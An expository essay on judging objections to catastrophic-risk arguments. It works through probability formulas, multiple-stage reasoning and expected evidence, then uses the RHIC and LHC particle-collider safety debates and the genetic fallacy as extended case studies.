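These error rates are from 2008 or earlier and come mostly from medicine, so they are only a rough guide to physics or AI. The right value of P(X|not-A) also depends on what counts as a flaw. A rounding mistake that turns 1.1 in a billion into 1.0 is an error, but it doesn't make the catastrophe more likely. Someone whose error rate is high because it includes every small slip should therefore use a low P(X|not-A). Combining the error rate for all mistakes with the danger from only the worst ones overstates the risk.

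### Could the uncertainty lower the estimate instead?

Ord and colleagues argue that the chance of a mistake is a reason to raise an extremely low estimate. When the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They accept the objection to this method that a mistake could have made the estimate too high as easily as too low, but only for arbitrary estimates.

The arithmetic in the paper's example supports its claim. The probability falls most if the catastrophe is impossible when the argument is flawed, dropping from one in a billion to 0.999 in a billion, or by a tenth of one percent. If the catastrophe instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance when the argument is flawed, as the paper assumes, the overall probability rises about a thousandfold.

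Very high estimates move down instead. Suppose an argument puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.9999 percent, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and the probability would be 50 percent if it is. The overall probability is then about 99.5 percent, and the chance of survival has risen from one in a million to one in 200. Estimates in the middle, such as the panel's 0.1 for the third step, could move either way, depending on the case.

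In Alexander's version of the reply, we return to our prior if an argument is flawed. Before seeing the election model, we would have given each candidate about an even chance, so any doubt about the model moves the incumbent's probability back towards 50 percent. But if Bob buys one of a billion lottery tickets, his chance of winning is still about one in a billion even if we have misunderstood the lottery, because we have no reason to think it is rigged in his favour.

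The reply of Ord and colleagues depends on P(X|not-A) being higher than the tiny estimate, because only then should the estimate rise. The lottery shows that this isn't true of every event. People who warn of a new danger therefore need a reason to think the catastrophe would be a real possibility if the safety argument failed. Ord and colleagues call P(X|not-A) the hardest term to estimate, and a critic who accepts their formula can still reject the 1 in 1,000 they use for it.

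*Advancing Certainty*, a post from the same community as Alexander's, makes the opposite complaint, that people there overcorrect for overconfidence. The formula can lead to this overcorrection if someone uses the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw for every event. But it doesn't set a universal minimum probability, and a very low probability can be reasonable when several independent arguments support it. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same theory give less protection, because one mistake could defeat both.

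Ord and colleagues admit that the method might be mistaken. They consider a case with a 90 percent chance that it is wrong and readers should accept the team's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that the right answer is one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the team's estimate.

### Applying the formula to a risk argument

For a risk argument, P(X|A) is the worrying probability that the argument supports, and P(X|not-A) is the probability that other considerations support. Refuting the argument lowers the probability to P(X|not-A), which need not be zero. In the four-step example, completely refuting the four steps would still leave the panel's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for other routes to catastrophe.

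The critic of the third step has probably not achieved a complete refutation. Suppose she worked out the energy only for small grains of the material, so that even if she is right, the panel would keep a credence of 0.01 that larger lumps could convert ordinary matter. After checking her work, the panel is 80 percent confident that her objection is sound. If it isn't, the panel will go back to 0.1. The new credence for the third step is

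0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.028.

| | Third step | All four steps | With other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| If the objection is sound | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| At 80 percent confidence | 0.028 | 0.00028 | 0.00038 |

The total falls by roughly two-thirds, from about 0.0011 to about 0.00038. More than half of what remains comes from the 20 percent chance that the critic is wrong, so rechecking an objection is often more useful than arguing about how strong it would be if sound. If the panel became 99 percent confident in her objection, the total would fall to about 0.00021. If the panel instead stayed 80 percent confident but decided that a sound objection would reduce the third step to zero, the total would be 0.0003.

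### When to multiply and when to add

When every step has to happen, the probabilities can be multiplied as long as each is conditional on the earlier steps, as the panel's are. This condition can matter because a careless laboratory is both more likely to let the material escape and less likely to stop it once it is out. The credence for the fourth step should therefore be based on laboratories that have already let the material escape, which are probably worse than average.

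When any one of several routes would be enough and no two can happen together, the total probability is the sum of their probabilities. If two routes are independent, both could happen, so the exact total is the sum minus their product. Subtracting the product makes almost no difference when the probabilities are small. The panel's 0.001 and 0.0001 add up to 0.0011, and the exact total is 0.0010999. It matters a lot when they are large, since two independent routes with a 50 percent chance each give a total of 75 percent rather than 100.

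An objection can also add a step. A critic might say that the material would have to survive exposure to air, and give that a 50 percent chance. This halves the four-step total only if the panel hadn't already accounted for exposure to air when it chose 0.1 for the third step.

### The dispute over many stages

Some people think that splitting an argument into many stages tends to make the overall probability too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican nominee for president, and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent.

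Arbital describes much the same problems that Carlsmith saw in his own six steps. Someone who had watched Trump win four stages would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than he had seemed, which is hard to allow for in advance. Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, turned out to be unnecessary because Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. And since people prefer moderate probabilities, anyone who wants a low overall probability can get it by listing more stages. Ten stages at 0.8 each give 11 percent overall. Reaching 90 percent takes about 0.99 at each stage, and many people would find 0.99 overconfident.

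Multiplying the right conditional probabilities gives the right answer by definition, so the fault must lie in the numbers or in the list of stages. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. One surprising nomination also can't show that the method usually gives answers that are too low, and Arbital accepts that a low probability for Trump might have been reasonable in advance. A single overall guess avoids the temptation to add stages, but it makes mistakes harder to find. If Silver had given only the overall 2 percent, nobody could have compared his figure for the last two stages with the market's.

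A useful check is to assume that the first few steps have come true and ask whether the remaining probability still seems right. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes doing this with his own 5 percent estimate for AI. He had given 65 percent to the development of the relevant systems by 2070, which implied that if such systems existed, he would be about 92 percent confident that humanity would avoid an existential catastrophe. He realised that he would be much more worried than that if he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and decided that 5 percent was too low.

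This check depends on how much a person trusts her later reactions. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now to match. He trusts his future self more on AI, mainly because that self will have seen more evidence, but he says this is a judgment call.

The opposite mistake is also possible, as the title of the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* suggests. If someone lists twenty independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 64 percent. People who use 5 percent to mean "unlikely" will reach an alarming total without evidence for any of the routes. A long list of routes needs the same check as a long list of steps, and routes that share a cause shouldn't count as independent.

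### Objections that everyone expected

How much an objection should move a credence also depends on whether people saw it coming. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky starts from an equation of the same form as the one used by Ord and colleagues. For a hypothesis H and possible evidence E,

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E).

Someone's current credence in H equals the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. If she is almost certain to see E, P(H|E) must be close to P(H), so seeing E can't change her credence much. It can change her credence a lot if E would be a surprise.

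Suppose a reader gives a credence of 0.2 to the claim that the panel made a serious mistake in the third step. Reports like this attract critics even when they are sound, so she puts the probability that somebody will object within a year at 99 percent if there is a mistake and 90 percent if there isn't. If somebody does object, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 and her credence rises only to about 0.22. A year with no objection would be more informative, lowering it to about 0.02. Now suppose instead that a physicist on the panel publicly withdraws support for the third step, and that the reader had put the probability of this at 10 percent if there was a mistake and 1 percent if there wasn't. The ratio is then 10, and her credence rises from 0.2 to about 0.71.

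These numbers cover only the fact that someone objected. If the objection contains a calculation she hadn't thought of, she should judge that separately as further evidence. Expecting an objection of this kind justifies a small update only to the extent that her old credence already allowed for it. If she knew that people raised the objection but never gave it any weight, she should now correct that mistake by as much as the objection deserves.

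The equation allows someone to predict which way her credence will probably move, though people sometimes think it rules this out. abramdemski explains why in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Someone who believes a universal law expects to become slightly more confident each time she looks for a counterexample, because she will probably find none. A small chance of finding one, which would destroy her belief, balances these likely small increases.

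Carlsmith describes a case, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace, in which a danger predictably looks worse before it probably goes away. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is large enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign halfway there. She expects to see no sign, in which case her estimate will rise to 10 percent. In the same way, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless can expect to become somewhat more worried as it gets closer.

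A person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she might later hold, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. So she should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that her credence will later be *x* times as high. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the probability of AI catastrophe at one in five million. Someone with that credence should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever raising it to 1 in 500. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99 percent should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to 99 percent, since that would multiply her doubt by 100.

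### Waiting for a reply

When a critic publishes an objection, a person's credence should already be the average of the credences she would have after each possible reply, weighted by how likely each reply is. People who disagree with the critic often say instead that they will wait for the experts to answer before changing their minds, while the critic's supporters often act as if no answer were coming.

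Suppose a full reply would settle whether the objection is sound. The reply has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, which would restore the old total of 0.0011, and an 80 percent chance of failing, which would leave 0.0002. The weighted average is 0.00038, the same figure as before. So the panel should use 0.00038 until the reply arrives, and it can expect to change its estimate then.

Carlsmith makes a similar point about people who refuse to take AI risk seriously until a leading journal publishes the case for it. Suppose one of them thinks such a paper has a 10 percent chance of appearing and would raise her credence to at least 1 percent. Then her credence should already be at least 0.1 percent.

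The lack of a reply can also be evidence that an objection is right. Suppose the defenders of the third step would publish a good reply within six months 90 percent of the time if they had one, and would publish nothing if they didn't. After six months without a reply, the chance that a good one exists falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent, and the panel's total falls to about 0.00022. But the 90 percent figure is reasonable only if the defenders have seen the objection and have a reason to answer it.

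## How objections were checked in the particle-collider debate

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A letter to *Scientific American* that July raised the possibility that the collider might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied and mentioned another danger, strange matter, which he compared to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Physicists then published arguments that RHIC was safe, and critics published objections to them. By 2008 the dispute had moved to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

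People feared three events:

- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a collision tipped a tiny region into a lower one, the region would expand at the speed of light and apparently leave nowhere fit for life.
- **Strange matter.** Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. A *strangelet* is a hypothetical particle that also contains strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, absorb it and attract another, until it had converted the whole planet. One with a positive charge would be harmless.
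- **Black holes.** If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC could make microscopic black holes. One that lasted long enough might swallow the Earth.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can produce. They have been striking the Moon, the Earth's atmosphere and one another for billions of years. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this fact to argue that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay, since comparable collisions had already happened naturally many times without doing so.

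The argument works only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest on the Moon, the debris flies on at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet would almost certainly break up before it stopped. In RHIC, two nuclei meet head-on, and a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. The Moon's survival could therefore be poor evidence that RHIC was safe.

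They replaced it with evidence from cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in interstellar gas until it became part of a new star, which it would then convert in an explosion like a supernova. Let p be the probability that one collision makes a slow strangelet. By their calculation, a star of the Sun's mass would contain a strangelet with probability 10¹⁶ × p. With 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars in a typical galaxy and 10¹⁰ years for strangelets to accumulate, about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars per galaxy would explode this way each year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could not be adding half as many again without anyone noticing. So

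2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p < 0.0025, which gives p < 10⁻¹⁹.

RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the annual risk had to be below 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this calculation. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

### Kent's objections to the bound

Anyone can find the mistake in that conclusion by multiplying. A risk of 2 in a billion per year for 500 million years adds up to one expected catastrophe. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed this out to them in January 2000. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he also calculated the bound for RHIC's planned ten years as 2 in 100 million, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. He thought it clear that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. For comparison,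 he scaled British limits on the risk from nuclear waste to the world's population and found that a consistent policy would require an annual risk well below 10⁻¹⁵.

Kent stressed that 120 was not an estimate of how many people RHIC would kill. A bound is the largest risk that the observations do not rule out, so the true risk could be zero. He thought it was exactly zero if current theory was right. He objected to presenting the bound as sufficient reassurance on its own.

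Brookhaven's safety review, the *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Wit Busza and three other physicists including Wilczek, had the same problem. It concluded that well-established physical laws firmly excluded all three disasters. But it also derived bounds on the risk from the survival of the Moon, and its first version said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, Busza and his co-authors removed the reassuring descriptions and relied on their theoretical arguments. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and the laboratory's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

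The CERN physicists did not change their position. Kent reports that De Rújula, who had written the 1999 paper with Dar and Heinz and led CERN's panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But the product is the expected loss if the risk is as high as the bound allows. Kent's objection was sound, but it should have changed the estimated probability of disaster very little. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) listed several ways the astronomical bounds could fail but stated that none of them affected the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. Readers who had relied on the theory could therefore keep roughly the same credence, though those who had relied only on the bounds had lost much of their reason for confidence.

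### The objection from survival

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a different flaw, in the use of the Earth's long survival as evidence that cosmic catastrophes are rare. Observers always find that their own planet has survived, however common such catastrophes are. Even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone around to think about it would be in a region that had been lucky so far. The likelihood ratio for the observation "we are still here" is therefore close to 1, which means it is almost no evidence that catastrophes are rare.

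This objection does not apply to evidence from objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and astronomers can see many very old stars. The supernova rates that Dar and colleagues used are also mostly evidence of this kind. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way because it travels at the speed of light, so we would see it only as it reached us.

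Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate how often catastrophes might destroy regions of space. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, before destruction became likely. They calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that these catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years in any one place. The Brookhaven review had suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as a collider, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from colliders below 10⁻¹².

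Kent objected to the correction as well. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he argued that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting a few billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's formation date would then be no evidence at all. It becomes evidence only if catastrophes also prevent later planets from forming, and an asteroid cannot hit a planet that does not exist yet. This is right about asteroids and probably about strangelets. It is less convincing about vacuum decay, which would ruin a region for any later planet, and vacuum decay is the danger for which the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper needs the formation date. (That version thanks Kent and two others for finding loopholes in the first.)

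Kent's other criticism seems stronger. Under the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, nature would trigger disasters only ten times as often as a collider, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody had shown that those assumptions were improbable enough to ignore in a calculation that gave a result of 10⁻¹².

RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom published their objection. Ord and colleagues treat the delay as evidence of how long experts can miss a flaw in an important argument. It is good evidence, although the repaired argument gave no reason to think RHIC was more dangerous than before.

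### Three arguments about black holes

When attention turned to the LHC, Giddings and Mangano built their safety case in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) so that each part would still hold if the one before it failed.

Physicists started with the standard view that black holes lose energy by emitting particles, known as Hawking radiation. On this view, a microscopic black hole should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Several separate derivations support the view, and quantum theory implies that a heavy object will decay unless a conservation law prevents it.

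Even if the black holes were stable, most would start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Charged particles slow down in matter, so the Earth would have stopped the lighter ones that cosmic rays made, and the Sun would have stopped the heavier ones, yet both still exist. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, but the two processes rest on similar quantum principles. If those principles failed completely, the black holes would keep their charge, and the Earth's survival would be evidence against the danger. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection weakens this inference from survival, though the survival of other stars like the Sun could support it instead.

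If the black holes were both stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a few from the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs, the extremely dense remains of dead stars, which would stop the black holes made by cosmic rays. How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer to consume the Earth than the Earth has left. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at every distance. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest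 possible growth in a star.

They concluded that there was no significant risk, and gave no probability.

### Plaga's objection and the reply

In August 2008, the physicist Rainer Plaga argued in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* that the earlier safety analysis had left out black holes that radiate weakly at first and so survive long enough to grow. He took the idea from a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. That earlier analysis had covered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate.

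In his example, the black hole reaches a mass of about one kilogram within milliseconds and then radiates 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth. Radiation pressure stops the black hole from growing further, but it still swallows about 17,000 tonnes of matter a year, and the heat and earthquakes would be catastrophic. Inside a white dwarf, the same black hole would add too little light for astronomers to notice and the star would survive, so the existence of old white dwarfs would not be evidence against such black holes.

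This is a well-aimed objection. It identifies an assumption in the safety argument and describes a case in which that assumption fails.

Giddings and Mangano replied the same month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). They calculated the power from the size of Plaga's black hole and got a tenth of a microwatt, smaller than his figure by a factor of about 10²³. They attributed the difference to his use of a formula that calculates power from mass, assuming the relation between mass and radius that holds without extra dimensions. Under that relation, black holes of the masses he considered would have a radius of at most 10⁻²⁰ centimetres, but his had a radius of about 10⁻⁵ centimetres. They added that his scenario assumed weaker radiation than usual, yet his black hole radiated enormously more than usual for its size.

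Plaga replied in a revised version of his paper that he had taken his power formula from Casadio and Harms and had used the ordinary formula only to fix its scale at a single mass. He agreed that the standard theory gives a figure 10²³ times smaller, but he was asking what happens if that theory is wrong. In his view, Giddings and Mangano had assumed the theory he was questioning.

### Judging the exchange from outside

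A reader who can't check the equations can still check whether each side explained what it needed to. In his answer, Plaga explains where his formula came from, but not why a black hole whose radiation is supposed to be suppressed should radiate 10²³ times more than the standard theory predicts for one of its size. That is a good reason to distrust the power figure, on which his heating scenario depends.

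Giddings and Mangano also left things unanswered. They called Plaga's model implausible for large black holes but deferred the explanation to a later comment. Their reply doesn't mention his separate objection that the lightest black holes might behave in ways nobody can yet calculate and might pass through white dwarfs without stopping. They also complained that he had misquoted them by leaving out the word "or", and he corrected the quotation. The mistake is a reason to check his other quotations, but it is irrelevant to how black holes behave.

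It also helps to look for someone who knows the disputed model and did not write either paper. Casadio, Fabi and Harms, two of whom had built the model Plaga borrowed, used it to study whether black holes could grow catastrophically in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009). According to Plaga, they accepted his general approach but argued against catastrophic growth. He agreed with their calculation but disputed one of its inputs. Growth would become catastrophic if the extra dimension curved over a distance of more than about 15 micrometres, and experiments had so far ruled out only distances above 44. The dispute had narrowed from whether his scenario made sense to whether that distance lay between about 15 and 44 micrometres, which better measurements could settle.

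The legal scholar Eric Johnson wrote *The Black Hole Case* (2009) to give courts tools for judging requests to stop the Large Hadron Collider, after one court dismissed such a suit for lack of jurisdiction. A judge considering a temporary injunction normally weighs how likely the claimant is to win and how much each side would lose in the meantime. Johnson thinks this method begins to fail when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. Almost any probability of that harm outweighs a delay to an experiment, so anyone with a frightening enough story would win, as in Pascal's mugging. A court therefore has to ask how reliable the competing arguments are. It can do some of this without ruling on the physics, by asking whether each side answered the other's main point, whether anyone repeated the calculations, and which claims each side later withdrew.

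Careful reading can catch technical mistakes too. Kent accidentally doubled the Brookhaven review's most pessimistic bound in his published paper. In 2015 he corrected the figure and thanked an Eric Johnson, presumably the same one, for querying it.

### Replication and red teams

Ord and colleagues admired how Giddings and Mangano's three arguments supported one another, but they did not think the LHC safety report should be the final word, because its argument might have a hidden flaw. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and only 1 in 10,000 arguments this good is seriously flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed would still have to be below 0.15 percent, and they said nobody had justified a figure that low.

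Giddings and Mangano's paper arguably contains part of the justification. The disaster requires extra dimensions to exist and black holes to lose their charge without evaporating, and a mistake about white dwarfs would not cause any of these. This answer is weaker against a flaw that nobody has thought of, or one that affects several parts of the argument at once. Ord and colleagues wanted an interdisciplinary group to estimate the missing quantities.

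They also recommended having other people repeat the calculations independently and using other theories and models to make separate estimates. These checks catch different mistakes. In 2008 Benjamin Koch, Marcus Bleicher and Horst Stöcker reached the same conclusion as Giddings and Mangano with similar arguments. Their agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but if Plaga was right that the analysis omitted a kind of black hole, both papers omitted it. Casadio and colleagues simulated the growth of black holes numerically where Plaga had used approximations, and he reported that the results broadly agreed when the inputs were the same, suggesting that the approximations were not the source of the disagreement.

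Ord and colleagues also recommended a procedure that the physicist Francesco Calogero proposed in 2000. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, while a red team of devil's advocates tries to show that there is a danger. The teams then repeatedly criticise each other's work and revise their own. Kent, Tegmark, Bostrom and Plaga did something like the red team's job, but they chose the task themselves, and some of their objections came after RHIC had started. An official red team could begin years earlier. Kent wanted the debate to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. He also wanted an acceptable level of risk agreed beforehand, so that nobody could choose the threshold after seeing the result.

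Everyone expects a red team to produce objections, so a list of them is almost no evidence of danger. Objections that the blue team still cannot answer after several rounds are much better evidence of danger, and if the red team finds none that last, that is much better evidence of safety.

### Years of safe running

The colliders' record of running without a disaster does not settle whether they are safe. If the annual risk were 14 percent, a collider would have only a 5 percent chance of running safely for 20 years, so 20 safe years would be fairly good evidence against risks that large. They would barely count against much smaller ones. Testing Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in a billion to the same standard would take about 1.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection weakens the evidence further, since nobody would be left to record a failure. A disaster might also be slow. *Agencies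 and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes the fear that strange matter could grow inside the Earth for many years before it overtook the planet.

The Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years is weaker evidence of RHIC's safety than it looks, which Kent thinks may explain the Brookhaven review's early overconfidence. On the review's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be practically zero (about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving.

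Using a collider to test the assumptions behind the fears can provide better evidence. Plaga proposed raising the LHC's energy by a factor of about two at a time, checking for signs of dangerous processes before each increase, and stopping at once if a long-lived black hole appeared. The original plan was to jump straight to more than five times the previous record energy and eventually to analyse only one collision in ten million. Someone who thinks Plaga's scenario is probably wrong could still support the smaller steps, because they would take some extra time but could reveal a mistake in the theory while the energies were still close to familiar ones.

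## What the objector's motives do and do not show

Some of the physicists who argued that colliders were safe worked for CERN, which wanted to run one. Kent reasonably asked for experts with no stake in the experiment, but the mistake he found in Dar and colleagues' conclusion would have been a mistake no matter who employed them.

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives the example of someone who opposes smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. We have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and we would have it even if the Nazi party had never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a similar mistake, in which people reject a factory owner's study of the factory's own pollution because the result suits the owner, even though the study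 could be sound.

We can infer that a belief is false from its bad origin only if we know that the process behind it produces mostly false beliefs. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, calls such a process *anti-reliable* and thinks real examples are rare. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable, like a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time. If we learn that someone got her answer from an eight-ball, we lose whatever reason her word gave us to believe it and return to the credence we had before she spoke. That credence may be very low, but only because the claim was already implausible.

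Admirable motives don't show that an objection is right, either. Klement imagines a politician who loses campaign contributions because of her position on gun control. We might applaud her courage, but she could easily be wrong about gun control.

The origin of a belief matters more when we can't examine the reasons for it ourselves. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that we can't search a chess game tree ourselves, so we trust a chess computer's move because we know how the program searches. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that doesn't matter now because experiments have since confirmed it. Yudkowsky advises giving priority to technical arguments where they exist, and being especially suspicious of accusations about origins when they are aimed at beliefs we already dislike.

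### What motive does affect

Motive can change how much we learn from the fact that someone objected. Suppose an advocate for a laboratory would object to 90 percent of flawed risk arguments and also to 90 percent of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so hearing that she objects should not change a reader's credence that the argument is flawed. If an outside reviewer would object to 60 percent of flawed arguments and 20 percent of sound ones, the ratio is 3. A reader who started with 50 percent credence in a flaw should raise it to 75 percent on hearing that the reviewer objects.

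| Objector | Objects if flawed | Objects if sound | Likelihood ratio | Credence in a flaw, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed advocate | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Outside reviewer | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Firm that attacks only serious threats | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% |

All of these figures are illustrative rather than measured. The firm in the last row ignores most bad arguments against its product because they will fail anyway, and pays critics to attack arguments that look likely to succeed, so its decision to object is mild evidence that the argument is sound. This is one of the few realistic ways for an objector to be anti-reliable, and it requires the firm to have an unusual tendency to object more often to sound arguments than to bad ones. Without that tendency, an ordinary financial interest takes the ratio to 1 at worst.

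Few real advocates are as predictable as the one in the first row. If an advocate objects to 95 percent of flawed arguments and 80 percent of sound ones, her objection is only weak evidence of a flaw. Her silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.2, which lowers the probability of a flaw from 50 percent to 20 percent. A habitual objector's concession can therefore be more informative than all her objections.

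A reader could estimate these rates for a real objector from her responses to earlier arguments that have since been settled. Few arguments about human extinction have been settled, so the record would have to come from related subjects, such as past warnings about chemicals or software. If she attacked nearly all of those warnings, including the ones that turned out to be right, her opposition to a new one is little evidence against it.

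An objection's content needs checking whatever the objector's motives, because the advocate with a ratio of 1 might present a correct calculation and the disinterested reviewer might have dropped a minus sign.

Knowing an objector's motive can help a reader decide where to look for mistakes. A commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* imagines a drug company whose scientists honestly and carefully show that a new drug doesn't cause the side effect most likely to keep it off the market. Every result in their report could be correct, but they may have missed other side effects because they spent nearly all their thinking on that one. A reader who knew what the company was worried about would spend less time rechecking its results and more time asking what it never tested.

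### Selected facts

The drug company's report is an example of *filtered evidence*, meaning evidence that reaches us only after someone has chosen which parts to pass on. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considers a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, with each equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and tells us that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Our credence that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

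- If she had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they were, the likelihood ratio is 2³ = 8, and the credence is 89 percent.
- If she picks three heads at random to report whenever there are at least three, we have learned only that there were at least three heads. This has a probability of 99.7 percent with one coin and 70 percent with the other, so the credence is about 59 percent.
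- If she reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the credence is about 6 percent.

The three flips really were heads in each case. Similarly, if the critic of the third step mentions three tests in which the material failed to convert ordinary matter, the panel should ask how many tests there were and how she chose those three.

A court tries to address this problem by hearing two opposed advocates, each with a reason to present what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious investigator when a question has only two possible answers, and less well when it has many. For example, in a dispute between a laboratory and campaigners who want it closed, neither side has much reason to mention a design that would make the laboratory's experiment safer and cheaper to continue.

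An argument still deserves attention when the objector has selected which evidence to present. A person who is irritated by an objection to her view usually knows the subject and has already heard the best arguments on her side. She can't assume that the objector is hiding evidence for her view that she hasn't heard, so the objector's facts still count against it. Someone who is new to the debate and has heard only one side has much better grounds for caution, and can remedy this by hearing the other side.

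Selected arguments can have the opposite effect from the one intended. The essay *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* treats each argument as a data point and examines what to infer when the speaker has withheld some. If a well-resourced advocate presents a poor argument as her best, she probably had nothing better. Suppose a company would find a strong objection 80 percent of the time if a risk argument were flawed and 20 percent of the time if it were sound, and would publish a weak one otherwise. A weak objection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, which lowers a 50 percent credence that the argument is flawed to 20 percent. This applies only if the company tried to find a strong objection. A weak objection from a passer-by is almost no evidence, because passers-by rarely produce strong ones whether or not the argument is flawed.

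### Would an answer change the objector's mind?

People sometimes told Yudkowsky that they had no reason to believe him about superintelligence because he had no PhD. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, he doubts that this was why they disagreed. He suspects that his claims reminded them of science fiction or doomsday cults, that they rejected the claims at once, and that they looked for a reason only when asked for one. He thinks they would have told him to come back with tenure if he had got a PhD.

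Yudkowsky thinks something like this happened to Eric Drexler, an early proponent of molecular nanotechnology. Critics asked him for technical details and a doctorate. Drexler spent six years producing both, and as far as Yudkowsky ever heard, none of those critics changed their minds.

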